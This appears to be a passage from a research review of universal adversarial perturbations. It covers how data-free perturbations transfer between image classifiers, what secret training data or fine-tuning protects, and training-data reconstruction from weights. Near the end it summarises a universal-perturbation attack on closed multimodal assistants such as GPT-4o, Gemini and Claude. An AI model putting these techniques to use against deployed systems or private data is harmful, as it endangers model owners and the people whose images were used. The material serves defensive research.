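The best recent evidence on how well perturbations carry over to transformers comes from attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran over a hundred such attacks under common conditions, mostly using ResNet-50 to compute the perturbations. MI-FGSM, a standard attack, succeeded on 57.9% of images against VGG-16 but only 14.5% against ViT, a widely used transformer. The strongest method, OPS, computes its gradients over many randomly altered inputs and succeeded on 90.6% of images against ViT.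 Transformers are therefore not inherently immune to perturbations computed on convolutional networks.

Using several sources also helped against transformers. When Wang and colleagues computed the standard attack on four convolutional networks together, its average success rate on four transformer-based targets rose from 22.8% to 54.4%. These results don't carry over directly to universal perturbations, which have to work on every image and, in the data-free case, are made without any of them. The benchmark also allows changes of up to 16 grey levels instead of 10. That increase raised PSP-UAP's average transfer from 59.6% to 85.0% when perturbations made on ResNet-50 were tested on three other convolutional networks.

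### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images, sharply reduces transfer. Lee and colleagues tested perturbations from ResNet-152 on versions of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2 trained with adversarial examples from several models. PSP-UAP fooled the first on 19.8% of images and the second on 13.1%, compared with 17.0% and 11.5% for TRM-UAP. PSP-UAP is much stronger than TRM-UAP on ordinary networks, but its lead here was less than 3 points.

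JPEG compression is a weaker defence against transfer than against attacks on the original network. For PSP-UAP perturbations made on ResNet-152, it lowered the average fooling rate on the other four networks from 77.7% to 65.4%, compared with a drop of 27 points on ResNet-152 itself. On AlexNet, the drop was only about 2 points.

Results for robust networks in the 2026 benchmark are harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a successful attack. One basic attack scores 7.5% against ViT but 39.7% against an adversarially trained network. Almost all the other attacks score at least as high on that network, which suggests the network mislabels many of the images without any attack. Counting only changed labels, as the fooling rate does, would remove most of this effect.

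*Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares 36 convolutional networks and transformers and finds that adversarial examples transfer significantly better when they are computed on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues used adversarially trained networks only as targets, so their results don't show whether data-free universal perturbations also transfer better when made on such networks.

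### Why figures from different papers don't line up

Comparisons between papers can be misleading, as GD-UAP's white-box results show. Liu and colleagues reran the method in PyTorch with the range prior and got a much higher rate on VGG-16 than the original results, but a much lower one on GoogLeNet. Lee and colleagues list the rerun's figures.

A better search would normally raise both rates, so different versions of the networks are probably part of the explanation. For example, the GoogLeNet in PyTorch's standard library uses batch normalisation, which the original design lacked.

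The first method offers a useful check, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues reran it too.

| Network | GD-UAP, original | GD-UAP, rerun | First method, original | First method, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 71.44% | 45.87% | 78.9% | 55.01% |
| VGG-16 | 63.08% | 90.01% | 78.3% | 75.36% |
| ResNet-152 | 37.3% | 45.96% | 84.0% | 57.36% |

Both methods lost about 25 points on GoogLeNet, although they work in very different ways and different groups reran them. This suggests that the newer GoogLeNet is harder to fool. On VGG-16, GD-UAP gained 27 points while the first method lost 3, so a more fragile network can't fully explain GD-UAP's gain. The change in its settings probably contributed. Running the original GD-UAP code on both versions of each network would separate the effect of the network from that of the settings.

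Tables that combine old and new results can also hide which network was tested. In the white-box tables of both Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, the "AlexNet" column gives 80.92% for Fast Feature Fool and 89.04% for class impressions. Those are the original results for CaffeNet, a similar but separately trained network. The same column also contains PyTorch results for AlexNet itself.

Reruns of the same method can give different results. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list SGA-UAP's white-box rate on GoogLeNet as 90.64% in one table and 88.46% in another, while Lee and colleagues give 92.12%. A difference of 2 or 3 points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

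Wang and colleagues recommend several practices that would make comparisons fairer:

- **Compare similar kinds of attack.** A method that transforms its inputs should compete with other methods that do so. Several newer attacks in the benchmark score lower than an older one of the same kind, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of unfair comparisons in earlier work.
- **Use the same, current weights.** PyTorch's image library has updated its ResNets with training that makes them more robust, so "ResNet-50" can mean networks of different strength. Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues describe their networks only as pre-trained.
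- **Save the attacked images before testing.** An image file stores whole-number pixel values within a fixed range, while an attack in memory may use fractions that saving would remove.
- **Report the computing cost.** For perturbations from VGG-16, DM-UAP took 2 hours 21 minutes, compared with 1 hour 29 minutes for SGA-UAP and 28 minutes for a basic method. Their average fooling rates, including the white-box result, were 69.81%, 67.10% and 60.91%.
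- **Test varied targets.** Wang and colleagues used convolutional networks, transformers and defended models, because success on one group often did not predict success on another.

A fair test of universal perturbations would also need the same bound, the same definition of success and several runs per method. Lee and colleagues' comparison of PSP-UAP with TRM-UAP meets most of these conditions, since both methods are data-free, use the same bound and have results from five runs. Their comparison of PSP-UAP with SGA-UAP is less reliable, because they give no spread for SGA-UAP and the later rerun produced lower transfer rates from all five sources.

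## Why perturbations made without data carry over

A PSP-UAP perturbation fools other convolutional networks on about 70% of images, although the attacker uses neither photographs nor the target's weights. Researchers have offered several explanations, but they mostly tested them with perturbations made from photographs or for single images, so their evidence applies only indirectly to perturbations made without data. Explanations based on the curvature of decision boundaries, which Zhang and colleagues mention, address why a single network has universal perturbations at all rather than why they carry over to other networks.

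### Similar filters in the early layers

The first layers of convolutional networks mostly detect edges, colours and simple textures, whatever the networks' design. If two networks have learned similar filters, a pattern that overactivates one network's filters should also overactivate the other's. Perturbations aimed at early layers should therefore transfer well, and better the more similar the two networks are.

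Liu and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of earlier data-free methods to their equal treatment of all layers, and TRM-UAP leaves out the late ones. Its white-box results show that targeting the early layers is enough to fool the source model, but someone would still have to record activations in the target model to check whether its early filters respond in the same way.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two networks respond internally to the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) cites earlier work in which most convolutional networks scored between 0.32 and 0.57 and the score helped estimate how often attacks transfer. This fits the explanation, but the scores are only moderate and aren't specific to the early layers.

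An attack on the other end of the network transfers about as well as TRM-UAP. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) uses ImageNet photographs to find a perturbation that changes the features entering the last layer, without targeting earlier activations. Across the five networks in the transfer tables, a perturbation made on one network fools the other four on 62.6% of images on average, compared with 60.0% for TRM-UAP. The comparison is loose because only FG-UAP uses photographs. The result also doesn't rule out the early filters as a reason for transfer, because any change to the last features has to pass through them.

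Transfer between convolutional networks and transformers is harder to explain by similarity. Perturbations that Ye, Cheng and Huang computed on three DeiT transformers fooled six convolutional networks on 42.3% of images on average, while perturbations computed on the convolutional networks fooled the transformers on 20.4%. Perturbations from DeiT-B fooled AlexNet on 53.06% of images, but those from AlexNet fooled DeiT-B on 15.13%. Two networks are equally similar in both directions, so similarity alone can't produce this difference, and the target's own sensitivity must matter too.

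*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) goes further and argues that hand-engineered features are no defence against perturbations made on neural networks. If so, these perturbations can work on a target that hasn't learned any filters. That is still compatible with a weaker version of the explanation, since people often design such features to measure edges, much as early filters do.

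### Class-like features and the labels they produce

A universal perturbation might instead carry over because it has features of its own, and other networks respond to them as they would to an object. The correlations between logits suggested that the perturbation affects the network's output more than the photograph does. Zhang and colleagues later examined where in VGG-16 this happens.

In one experiment, a network received 100 photographs, a perturbation made with Cosine-UAP, and the sum of each photograph and the perturbation. At each layer, every filter's response was averaged over the whole image, which gave one list of numbers per input. The list for each sum was compared, by cosine similarity, with the lists for the photograph and the perturbation alone. In the first few layers, the sum was closer to the photograph. In most later layers, especially the deep ones, it was much closer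 to the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for GD-UAP, although the perturbation was less dominant in the last few layers.

In this result, the photograph dominates in the early filters, so the perturbation's influence must grow on its way through the network. A small disturbance in the early layers could still start that growth.

The analysis covers only the source model. If other networks respond to the features in the same way, the most common label for perturbed images should be the same in the source and target models. Ye, Cheng and Huang list this label for nine networks, each attacked with its own perturbation. It was "brain coral" for GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, which gave that label to between 82% and 93% of images. AlexNet, the two ResNets and the three transformers each had a different label.

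The dominant label depends partly on the attacker's inputs, not only on the network. When Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations from photographs of a single class, the dominant label changed with the choice of class. They also added random noise that changed 42.7% of VGG-16's labels, and only 50 of the 50,000 images became brain coral. The agreement on brain coral therefore doesn't mean that this class takes up a large part of the space of possible images, which is what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had suggested about dominant labels in general.

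A more direct test is to aim a perturbation at a chosen class and see whether another network also gives that label. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reports this test with a ResNet-18 and ten broad classes made from ImageNet. The most effective parts of the universal perturbations looked like the target class to a person, with shapes such as birds and dogs' heads. Even so, the chosen label carried over to a second ResNet-18 and to a VGG-16 much less often than it did with perturbations made for single images.

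Perturbations often fail to produce their intended label on other networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, describes earlier work in which perturbations for single images often fooled other networks but rarely produced that label. Stronger features may help the label transfer. In *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), the attack whose labels transferred better also made the features of different images more alike. The two attacks differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

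The fooling rate counts any change of label, so a perturbation can transfer well by this measure even if the two networks classify the perturbation itself differently. Class-like features explain why the source model gives most images the same label, but they explain transfer only if the target model also responds strongly to them. The ResNet-152 perturbation of Ye, Cheng and Huang fools VGG-16 on 86.05% of images. A simple but missing test is to compare the new labels with the label VGG-16 gives to the perturbation alone. This would show whether the perturbation also dominates VGG-16's predictions.

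### A shared weakness for repetitive texture

Stripes, checkerboards and procedural noise can be made without any network's weights, and they fool many networks. Convolutional networks therefore share some sensitivity to repetitive patterns, and an optimised perturbation may transfer because it contains such patterns.

If so, the same images should resist perturbations made on different networks. Zhang and colleagues counted the validation images that kept their label on each network and compared the groups. The last column shows how many images two groups would share by chance, which is the product of their sizes divided by 50,000.

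| Networks | Resistant on the first | Resistant on the second | Resistant on both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 | 4,745 | 4,890 | 2,749 | 464 |
| VGG-16 and ResNet-152 | 1,309 | 4,890 | 1,035 | 128 |
| AlexNet and VGG-16 | 1,748 | 1,309 | 658 | 46 |
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 | 1,309 | 1,816 | 962 | 48 |

The overlap is 6 to 20 times what chance would produce. In what they call a preliminary check, Zhang and colleagues noticed repetitive patterns in resistant images. These patterns may partly explain the overlap, since a photograph with strong texture could activate the same filters as the perturbation and mask its effect.

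A simpler explanation for the overlap is that some photographs are easy enough that every network labels them with a wide margin, so they would resist almost any disturbance. Comparing images with equal margins would show whether texture matters too. The counts also match the fooling rates of perturbations made with ImageNet images, each tested on its own source model, so they don't measure transfer or the effect of data-free perturbations.

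Experiments that change the texture provide better evidence. *Texture Re-scalable* (2024) restricts the perturbation to a small tile, repeated across and down the image. In tests on eight convolutional networks, this raised fooling rates and transfer for both data-free and data-dependent methods. The circle texture from PD-UA has a similar effect. In figures that Zhang and colleagues list for perturbations made on VGG-16, adding the circles to GD-UAP raised its average fooling rate on four other networks from 31.0% to 35.5%.

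But texture explains only part of the transfer. At the same bound, the unoptimised circles fool VGG-16 and ResNet-152 far less often than PSP-UAP perturbations made on other networks do. Optimising on the source model must therefore add something beyond a repetitive pattern that also works on the target.

### Overfitting to images and to the source model

Data-free perturbations could also transfer well because the attacker has no images to overfit to. A perturbation made from photographs may exploit details of those photographs, while one made from noise would have to rely on more general weaknesses. PSP-UAP's results seem to fit this explanation, because it does worse than SGA-UAP on the source model but better on other networks.

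Comparing the two versions of AT-UAP is fairer, and the result counts against this explanation. Adding training images barely changed the method's average transfer rate, which should have fallen if the images caused harmful overfitting.

Perturbations made from a small set of photographs can overfit to them, and Zhang and colleagues consider this the main reason early methods needed so many. But randomly altering the photographs largely solved the problem for Cosine-UAP, and SGA-UAP transferred much better with more photographs. An attacker can therefore keep using photographs and reduce this kind of overfitting by adding variety.

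Making a perturbation without data also does nothing to prevent it from overfitting to the source model. Lee and colleagues argue that raising a network's activations encourages overfitting, because the search can exploit responses that other networks lack. Wang and colleagues' results show how severe overfitting can be for attacks on single images. An attack that takes one large step succeeded on 49.2% of images on ResNet-50, its source, and 54.6% on VGG-16. With ten smaller steps, the success rate rose to 99.6% on ResNet-50 but fell to 36.5% on VGG-16.

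Several methods improve transfer by adding variety to the search. Randomly resizing the jigsaw perturbation for VGG-16 during training raised its average fooling rate on four other networks from 52.1% to 57.1%. DM-UAP (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) adds variety by changing the weights, and PSP-UAP does so by varying the crops.

These gains suggest that data-free perturbations transfer despite the lack of images rather than because of it. The methods that transfer best replace the missing photographs with varied inputs that resemble them in some way.

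### The training images that source and target share

Mopuri and Garg point out that all the networks in their transfer tests were trained on the same ImageNet data. So were the networks in the standard tests that followed. In these tests, even an attacker without photographs therefore starts with a network trained on the same images as the target.

The standard tests can't show how much the shared training set matters, because they vary only the designs of the source and target networks and the images that the attacker uses. Comparing data-free with data-dependent methods doesn't help, since that changes what the attacker feeds to the source model, not what the model has already learned. A high transfer rate could therefore mean that the perturbation exploits weaknesses of convolutional networks in general, or only weaknesses that come from learning ImageNet.

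*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes how similar training data could make perturbations transfer between networks. Photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the correct label but that a small perturbation can reverse. The paper calls these non-robust features. Networks trained on the same kind of data, even on different photographs, learn many of the same features, so a perturbation that reverses them in one network also reverses them in another.

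Park and colleagues tested how far this applies to universal perturbations. They gave each photograph a random new label, added a perturbation aimed at that label, and trained a new network on the resulting images, so only the perturbations connected the images with their labels. The network was correct on 74.5% of ordinary test images when the perturbations had been made for single images, but on only 23.2% when they were universal. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. They conclude that universal perturbations use non-robust features much less than single-image perturbations do, so this mechanism probably explains less of their transfer.

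Few experiments vary the training data directly. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks of the same design, with anywhere from none to all of their training images in common, and tested how well attacks on single images transferred between them. The share of common images correlated strongly with transfer on CIFAR-100 (0.81) and Mini-ImageNet (0.82), weakly on Fashion-MNIST (0.32) and negatively on CIFAR-10 (−0.43). Richards and colleagues have no explanation for the differences. Even when two networks had no training images in common, their images came from the same collection, so the tests don't show how well attacks transfer when the source network learned from a different kind of picture.

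Attacks can transfer even between models that learned separate sets of classes. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021), which split ImageNet classes this way, one attack caused average error rates of 26% to 30% on the target networks, and a second caused rates of 48% to 61%. For sensor data, however, *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) reports poor transfer between models that learned from different distributions.

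Training two models on the same data doesn't guarantee that perturbations will transfer between them. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a task on which perturbations don't transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), perturbations transferred poorly between networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different objectives, such as recognising labels and filling in missing parts of an image.

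Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) made the most thorough attempt to separate these influences in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 deepfake detectors, which judge whether a picture of a face is real, by combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of manipulated images. For each of these properties, they compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that did not, keeping the other properties matched. The table shows how many percentage points sharing each property added to the success rate of two attacks on single images.

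| What source and target share | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Shared training data made little difference to AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, but it made a large difference to CW–EOT, which randomly rotates, shifts and rescales the image during the search. PSP-UAP uses similar transformations, so the CW–EOT results may be the better guide to it. This is only a guess, because AutoAttack and CW–EOT also have different objectives and neither is universal.

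### Combining and separating the explanations

Most of these explanations are compatible. Two networks trained on the same photographs could learn similar early filters and a similar sensitivity to texture. A perturbation that exploits both could then produce class-like features in the deeper layers. The exception is the idea that not using data helps in itself, which fits the evidence poorly.

A short calculation shows how they could fit together. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss, which gives the direction in which small pixel changes raise the loss fastest. Adding δ then raises the loss by roughly

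g·δ = ‖g‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between g and δ. The bound limits ‖δ‖, so the attack depends on how sensitive the target is (‖g‖) and how well a perturbation made on the source lines up with the target's gradient (cos θ). Cox and Bunzel describe an account from 2018 that names these two factors and adds a third, the variability of the loss that the attacker optimises on the source.

Similar filters and shared training data would mainly improve the alignment, while susceptibility to texture would increase the target's sensitivity. Varying the source model's weights, as DM-UAP does, plausibly addresses the third factor. Under the formula, transfer from model A to model B can also differ from transfer from B to A, because ‖g‖ depends only on the target. However, the formula is an approximation for small changes, and a change of ten grey levels may be too large for it.

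Work from 2025 and 2026 mainly adds measurements to this account. Mamede and colleagues found that the most important shared property changed with the attack, which implies that there may be no single reason why perturbations transfer. *Defense That Attacks* shows that how a network learns affects transfer even when the task stays the same. Adversarially trained targets kept 48.09% accuracy under attacks made on ordinary networks, but only 13.16% under attacks made on other adversarially trained networks. The paper attributes the difference to robust features that adversarially trained networks share. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had already argued that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones.

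An experiment on the data-free case could follow the design of Mamede and colleagues. The source would learn from half of the photographs in 500 ImageNet classes. Targets of the same design would learn from equally many photographs, chosen in four ways:

| What the target learns from | What a drop from the row above would indicate |
|---|---|
| The same photographs as the source | (starting point) |
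| The other half, from the same classes | The individual photographs matter |
| Photographs from the other 500 classes | The shared classes matter |
| Scenes from Places365 | The shared collection matters |

Measuring the fooling rate does not require correct labels, so every target network could be tested on the same photographs. Networks may classify unfamiliar pictures with less confidence and change their labels more easily, so each result would need a comparison with random noise of equal strength. Repeating the experiment with other network designs and several training runs would show how much the results depend on the design or the training run.

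The same networks could help separate the other explanations. Researchers could test the role of early filters by copying the source's first layers into some of the targets and freezing them while the other layers train. If transfer rose sharply, similar filters would be an important cause. They could test the role of texture by scrambling the perturbation so that it keeps its mix of coarse and fine detail but loses its shapes. If it still transferred well, the shapes, and any class they suggest, would matter little.

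## What keeping a training set secret protects

Keeping a training set secret withholds the images from an attacker, but making a universal perturbation mainly requires a network's weights. How much the secrecy helps therefore depends on which networks the attacker can get.

| What is public | What the attacker lacks | What fills the gap | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's weights | The training images | A data-free method, run on the target itself | Strong for convolutional networks |
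| Another model for the same task | The images and the target's weights | Transfer from the public model | Good for ordinary convolutional networks, poor for adversarially trained ones |
| Neither of these | The images, the weights and any model trained on similar data | Transfer from a model for a different task, or a pattern drawn without a model | Thin |

### Public weights, secret images

If a model's owner publishes its weights, keeping the training images secret does little to protect it from universal perturbations. On convolutional networks, PSP-UAP came within about 4 points of an attack that used the real training images, and an attacker can usually close most of that gap by using unrelated photographs.

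These tests only simulated secrecy, since the networks were all trained on ImageNet, which is public. Mopuri and Garg also ran Fast Feature Fool on networks trained on Places-205, again without images. It fooled the CaffeNet-type network on 87.61% of images and GoogLeNet on 78.08%, both higher rates than for the ImageNet versions. The result is not limited to ImageNet, though both datasets consist of ordinary photographs.

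Lee and colleagues compared only data-free methods on the transformer DeiT3, so PSP-UAP's failure there isn't clear evidence that keeping the training set secret protects the network. An attacker who had the training images might have failed too.

### Secret weights, but a public model for the same task

If the owner also withholds the weights, the attacker has to rely on transfer, which can work well against ordinary convolutional networks but works poorly against adversarially trained ones.

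In the standard tests, the source and target networks had learned from the same images. When an owner keeps a training set secret, the source network is instead a public model that has learned the same task from someone else's images. Two clinics, for instance, could each train a classifier on their own photographs of skin lesions. For attacks on single images, Richards and colleagues found that the effect of overlap between training sets depended on the dataset. The main tests of data-free universal perturbations didn't vary the overlap.

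### When the source learned from different data

Mopuri and Garg came closer to a test of secrecy by computing perturbations on ImageNet networks and adding them to the inputs of networks trained on Places-205. They reported how much each fooling rate changed, but not the new rates. Their text describes the changes as drops, which allows a rough reconstruction:

| Network | Fast Feature Fool on ImageNet | Change | Implied rate on Places-205 | First method on ImageNet | Change | Implied rate on Places-205 |
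|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 80.92% | 18.59 | 62% | 93.1% | 30.05 | 63% |
| VGG-16 | 47.10% | 3.96 | 43% | 78.3% | 18.89 | 59% |
| GoogLeNet | 56.44% | 6.10 | 50% | 78.9% | 24.50 | 54% |

Mopuri and Garg conclude that their method, Fast Feature Fool, transfers far better to networks trained on other data because its fooling rates changed less. But if the changes are drops, the first method still fooled more images on all three networks. On VGG-16, Fast Feature Fool kept 92% of its original fooling rate and the first method kept 76%, but the first method started much higher and remained ahead by about 16 points. A small change doesn't imply a high rate, since a perturbation that fooled only 10% of images on both networks would show no change.

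The direction of the changes matters for GoogLeNet. If Fast Feature Fool's rate rose by 6.10 points, it would reach about 63%, above the first method's 54%. This is possible because the Places-205 version of GoogLeNet was easier to fool when attacked directly. On VGG-16, a rise would bring Fast Feature Fool to 51%, still below the first method.

Both kinds of perturbation seem to remain fairly effective when the target network was trained on different photographs from the source. The test favoured the attacker in one respect, since the source and target networks had the same design, apart from small differences between CaffeNet and AlexNet. Mopuri and Garg also don't report how often random noise fools the Places-205 networks, so it is unclear how much of each fooling rate is due to targets that any noise would easily fool.

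A harder test starts from a network for medical images. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a generator that takes a picture and returns an altered version within the bound. The change differs from picture to picture, so it isn't a universal perturbation in the usual sense, but the attacker trains the generator only once. A fixed classifier guides the training. If a lists the classifier's logits for the clean picture, a′ lists those for the altered one, and c is the original class, the generator maximises

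−log( exp(a′_c − a_c) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ) ).

This value rises when the logit of the original class falls relative to the changes in the other logits. Using it instead of a loss that ignores the clean picture increased ResNet-152-to-VGG-16 transfer from 79.21% to 86.95%.

The paper's headline success rate of about 99% comes from generators trained on paintings, comics or other unrelated pictures but guided by classifiers trained on ImageNet, so it is weak evidence about what keeping a training set secret protects. In the more relevant test, the guide was CheXNet, which detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The table shows how often the resulting perturbations fooled ImageNet networks at a bound of 10.

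| Generator's training pictures | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gaussian noise as the perturbation) | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
| Paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 29.00% |
| Comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |

When both the classifier and the generator were trained on X-rays, the attack beat noise by less than 4 points on two of the three networks. Comics, which any attacker can get, raised the advantage to between 15 and 25 points. The success rates of about 88% and 72% in the paper's conclusion are for changes of up to 32 grey levels, at which noise alone fools VGG-19 on 61.07% of images.

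Even this test may not fully separate the source's training data from the targets'. CheXNet's developers started from weights trained on ImageNet, so unless Naseer and colleagues used a version trained from scratch, the source and the targets had ImageNet in common.

### Networks fine-tuned from public weights

As with CheXNet, owners with few images often take a network that someone else trained on a large public collection and continue training it on their own images, which is known as fine-tuning. The owner can keep the images, the task and the final weights secret, but the attacker can download the weights that fine-tuning started from.

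This shared pre-training makes transfer easier. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) reports that adversarial examples transfer better between networks when fine-tuning is used than between networks trained independently. In *Renofeation* (2020), an attack built on the pre-trained network fooled networks fine-tuned from it, but retrained networks resisted it. The attack also succeeded less often the further a network's weights had moved from the pre-trained ones. Fine-tuning itself may also weaken a network, since *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) found fine-tuned networks more sensitive to perturbations than networks trained only on the target data.

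For universal perturbations, however, two studies of fine-tuned networks reached very different results. The first, *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020), took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, on the object photographs of Caltech-101, and on an insurer's private documents, which included medical records and pictures of allergic skin. The attacker had only the original ImageNet weights.

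Their own method computes a separate perturbation for each picture, in ten steps that push the pre-trained network's logits away from their original values. They compared it with existing universal perturbations. The study calls its results fooling rates, but the weakest attacks score barely above the error rate on clean images, so the figures are probably error rates. Averaged over the nine combinations of network and dataset that have results for every method, they are:

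| Attack | Average rate |
|---|---|
| None (error on clean images) | 12.1% |
| First universal method | 16.9% |
| GD-UAP | 19.9% |
| Separate perturbation for each picture | 25.9% |

On the insurance documents, GD-UAP raised the average error rate from 12.2% to 18.5%. This is a weak attack, especially since the source and target had the same design. When the designs differed, the study's own method averaged only 15.04%, compared with a clean error rate of 11.6%. These results suggest that secret data and fine-tuning gave the owner considerable protection against the methods of the time, although the study calls the rates "alarmingly significant".

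Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, got much stronger results by targeting the network's early layers, whose weights they found changed less during fine-tuning than those of the late layers. Their method, L4A, looks for a single δ that produces the strongest possible responses in the first layer or two of the pre-trained network. It adds δ to ImageNet images and to noise. The noise varies in mean and spread because the owner's pictures may be brighter or have more contrast than ImageNet's.

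They tested the perturbations on networks fine-tuned for ten tasks, such as recognising pets, cars and aircraft. The table gives the average error rate after the attack, which could change each pixel by at most about 13 grey levels.

| Pre-trained network | Fast Feature Fool, no data | First method, ImageNet images | L4A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 48.55% | 43.86% | 72.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.86% | 55.16% | 77.80% |
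| ViT (transformer) | 77.69% | 55.16% | 95.30% |

These figures include errors that the networks would make without the perturbations, and the comparison of methods doesn't list those separately. The averages also combine very different results. Perturbations made on ResNet-101 led to an error rate of 94.99% for pets but only 11.40% for house numbers.

L4A hardly needs images. On ResNet-101, it did only 1.52 points worse with noise alone than with noise and ImageNet photographs. Its success on the transformer also shows that data-free attacks can work on transformers, despite PSP-UAP's poor results on DeiT3. The two results are hard to compare because the tests used different transformers, bounds and measures.

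A perturbation's strength on the public network is a poor guide to its strength on networks fine-tuned from it. The first method caused an error rate of 88.14% on ImageNet but 43.86% after fine-tuning, while a basic version of L4A caused 37.44% on ImageNet and 66.95% after fine-tuning. Ban and Dong attribute this to gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradients a method gets from different images. It is 0.61 for L4A and 0.002 for the first method. If the gradients for all images point in similar directions, the same δ should also work on the owner's images. But the correlation they report depends on L4A, since among the seven other methods, the one with the lowest alignment did best after fine-tuning.

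Longer fine-tuning didn't remove the weakness. On STL-10, a set of images of everyday objects, fine-tuning from the 5th to the 19th pass through the data raised accuracy on clean images by 1.63 percentage points but cut accuracy under attack from 55.02% to 28.96%.

Later attacks make similar assumptions about what the attacker knows. *Downstream agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou et al., 2023) studies universal perturbations and visible patches for an attacker who knows neither the pre-training data nor the owner's data and task. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) extends the idea to other tasks, such as object detection, but requires access to the image being attacked.

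### Public encoders and closed commercial models

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, apply the same reasoning to commercial models that answer questions about pictures. Providers keep the weights of these models private, but anyone can download vision-language encoders, which are networks trained to match pictures with text. The researchers used several of these encoders together to compute universal perturbations, each designed to make a model describe any picture as if it showed a chosen target image.

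Each perturbation was computed from 20 ordinary photographs and tested on 30 others, with a perturbation bound of 16. The attack counted as a success if the model's description of the altered picture was similar enough to its description of the target image. It succeeded on 61.7% of pictures with GPT-4o, 56.7% with Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% with Claude. An older universal method, adapted to the same task, reached 38.0%, 36.8% and 8.7%.

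The method does use photographs, and with only two, success on GPT-4o fell to 9.0%. But the photographs came from a public competition set, so the provider could not have prevented the attack by guarding its own images. The results don't show how much the attack depends on overlap between the encoders' training data and that of the commercial models, because outsiders can't measure that overlap. Success also depends heavily on the target model, as the large gap between Claude and the other two models shows.

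### What the weights reveal about the images

Publishing a model's weights can also expose its training images, but recovering those images is a different problem from making a class impression, which shows only class-level patterns. Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025) note in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* that raising a class score generally yields prototypes of the class rather than specific training images.

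*On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who gets pictures of cats and dogs, but not the exact ones in the training set. The attacker has still learned what sort of data the owner used.

To recover actual examples, an attacker has to use the traces that individual images leave in the weights. For certain networks with two classes, long training brings the weights θ close to a state in which

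θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ).

Here Φ is the network's output, xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label (1 or −1), and the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. λᵢ is positive only for images closest to the decision boundary and zero for the rest. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that Haim and others introduced in 2022. The attack searches for images and values of λ that make the two sides of the equation match. It can recover only the images closest to the boundary, because the others don't contribute to the sum.

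Whether training images can be recovered from a network's weights depends partly on the network's size. A training set of n images with d numbers each contains d × n unknowns, and each of the network's p parameters provides roughly one equation. Iurada and colleagues show for a simplified network, whose first layer is random and fixed, that the weights contain enough information to identify the training images once p is well above d × n. In one test, they used 100 CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 numbers each (d × n = 307,200) and ten times as many parameters, and recovered copies of all 100 images that looked very similar to the originals.

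The standard ImageNet networks are far below this threshold. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images of 150,528 numbers each, so d × n is about 180 billion, while VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters, roughly 1,300 times fewer. By this rule, no one should expect to recover all of ImageNet from VGG-16, but the rule doesn't exclude recovering some individual images. It is also less reassuring for an owner who trains a large network on a few hundred scans.

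*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf et al., 2026) makes the search easier by also using the weights from before training. Each training step changes the first layer's weights by a combination of training images, so the total change shows which combinations of pixels to search. On synthetic data, this roughly halved the required network width. The networks were small, fully connected and trained on 10 or 100 CIFAR-10 images, but the approach is relevant to fine-tuning because the starting weights are often public.

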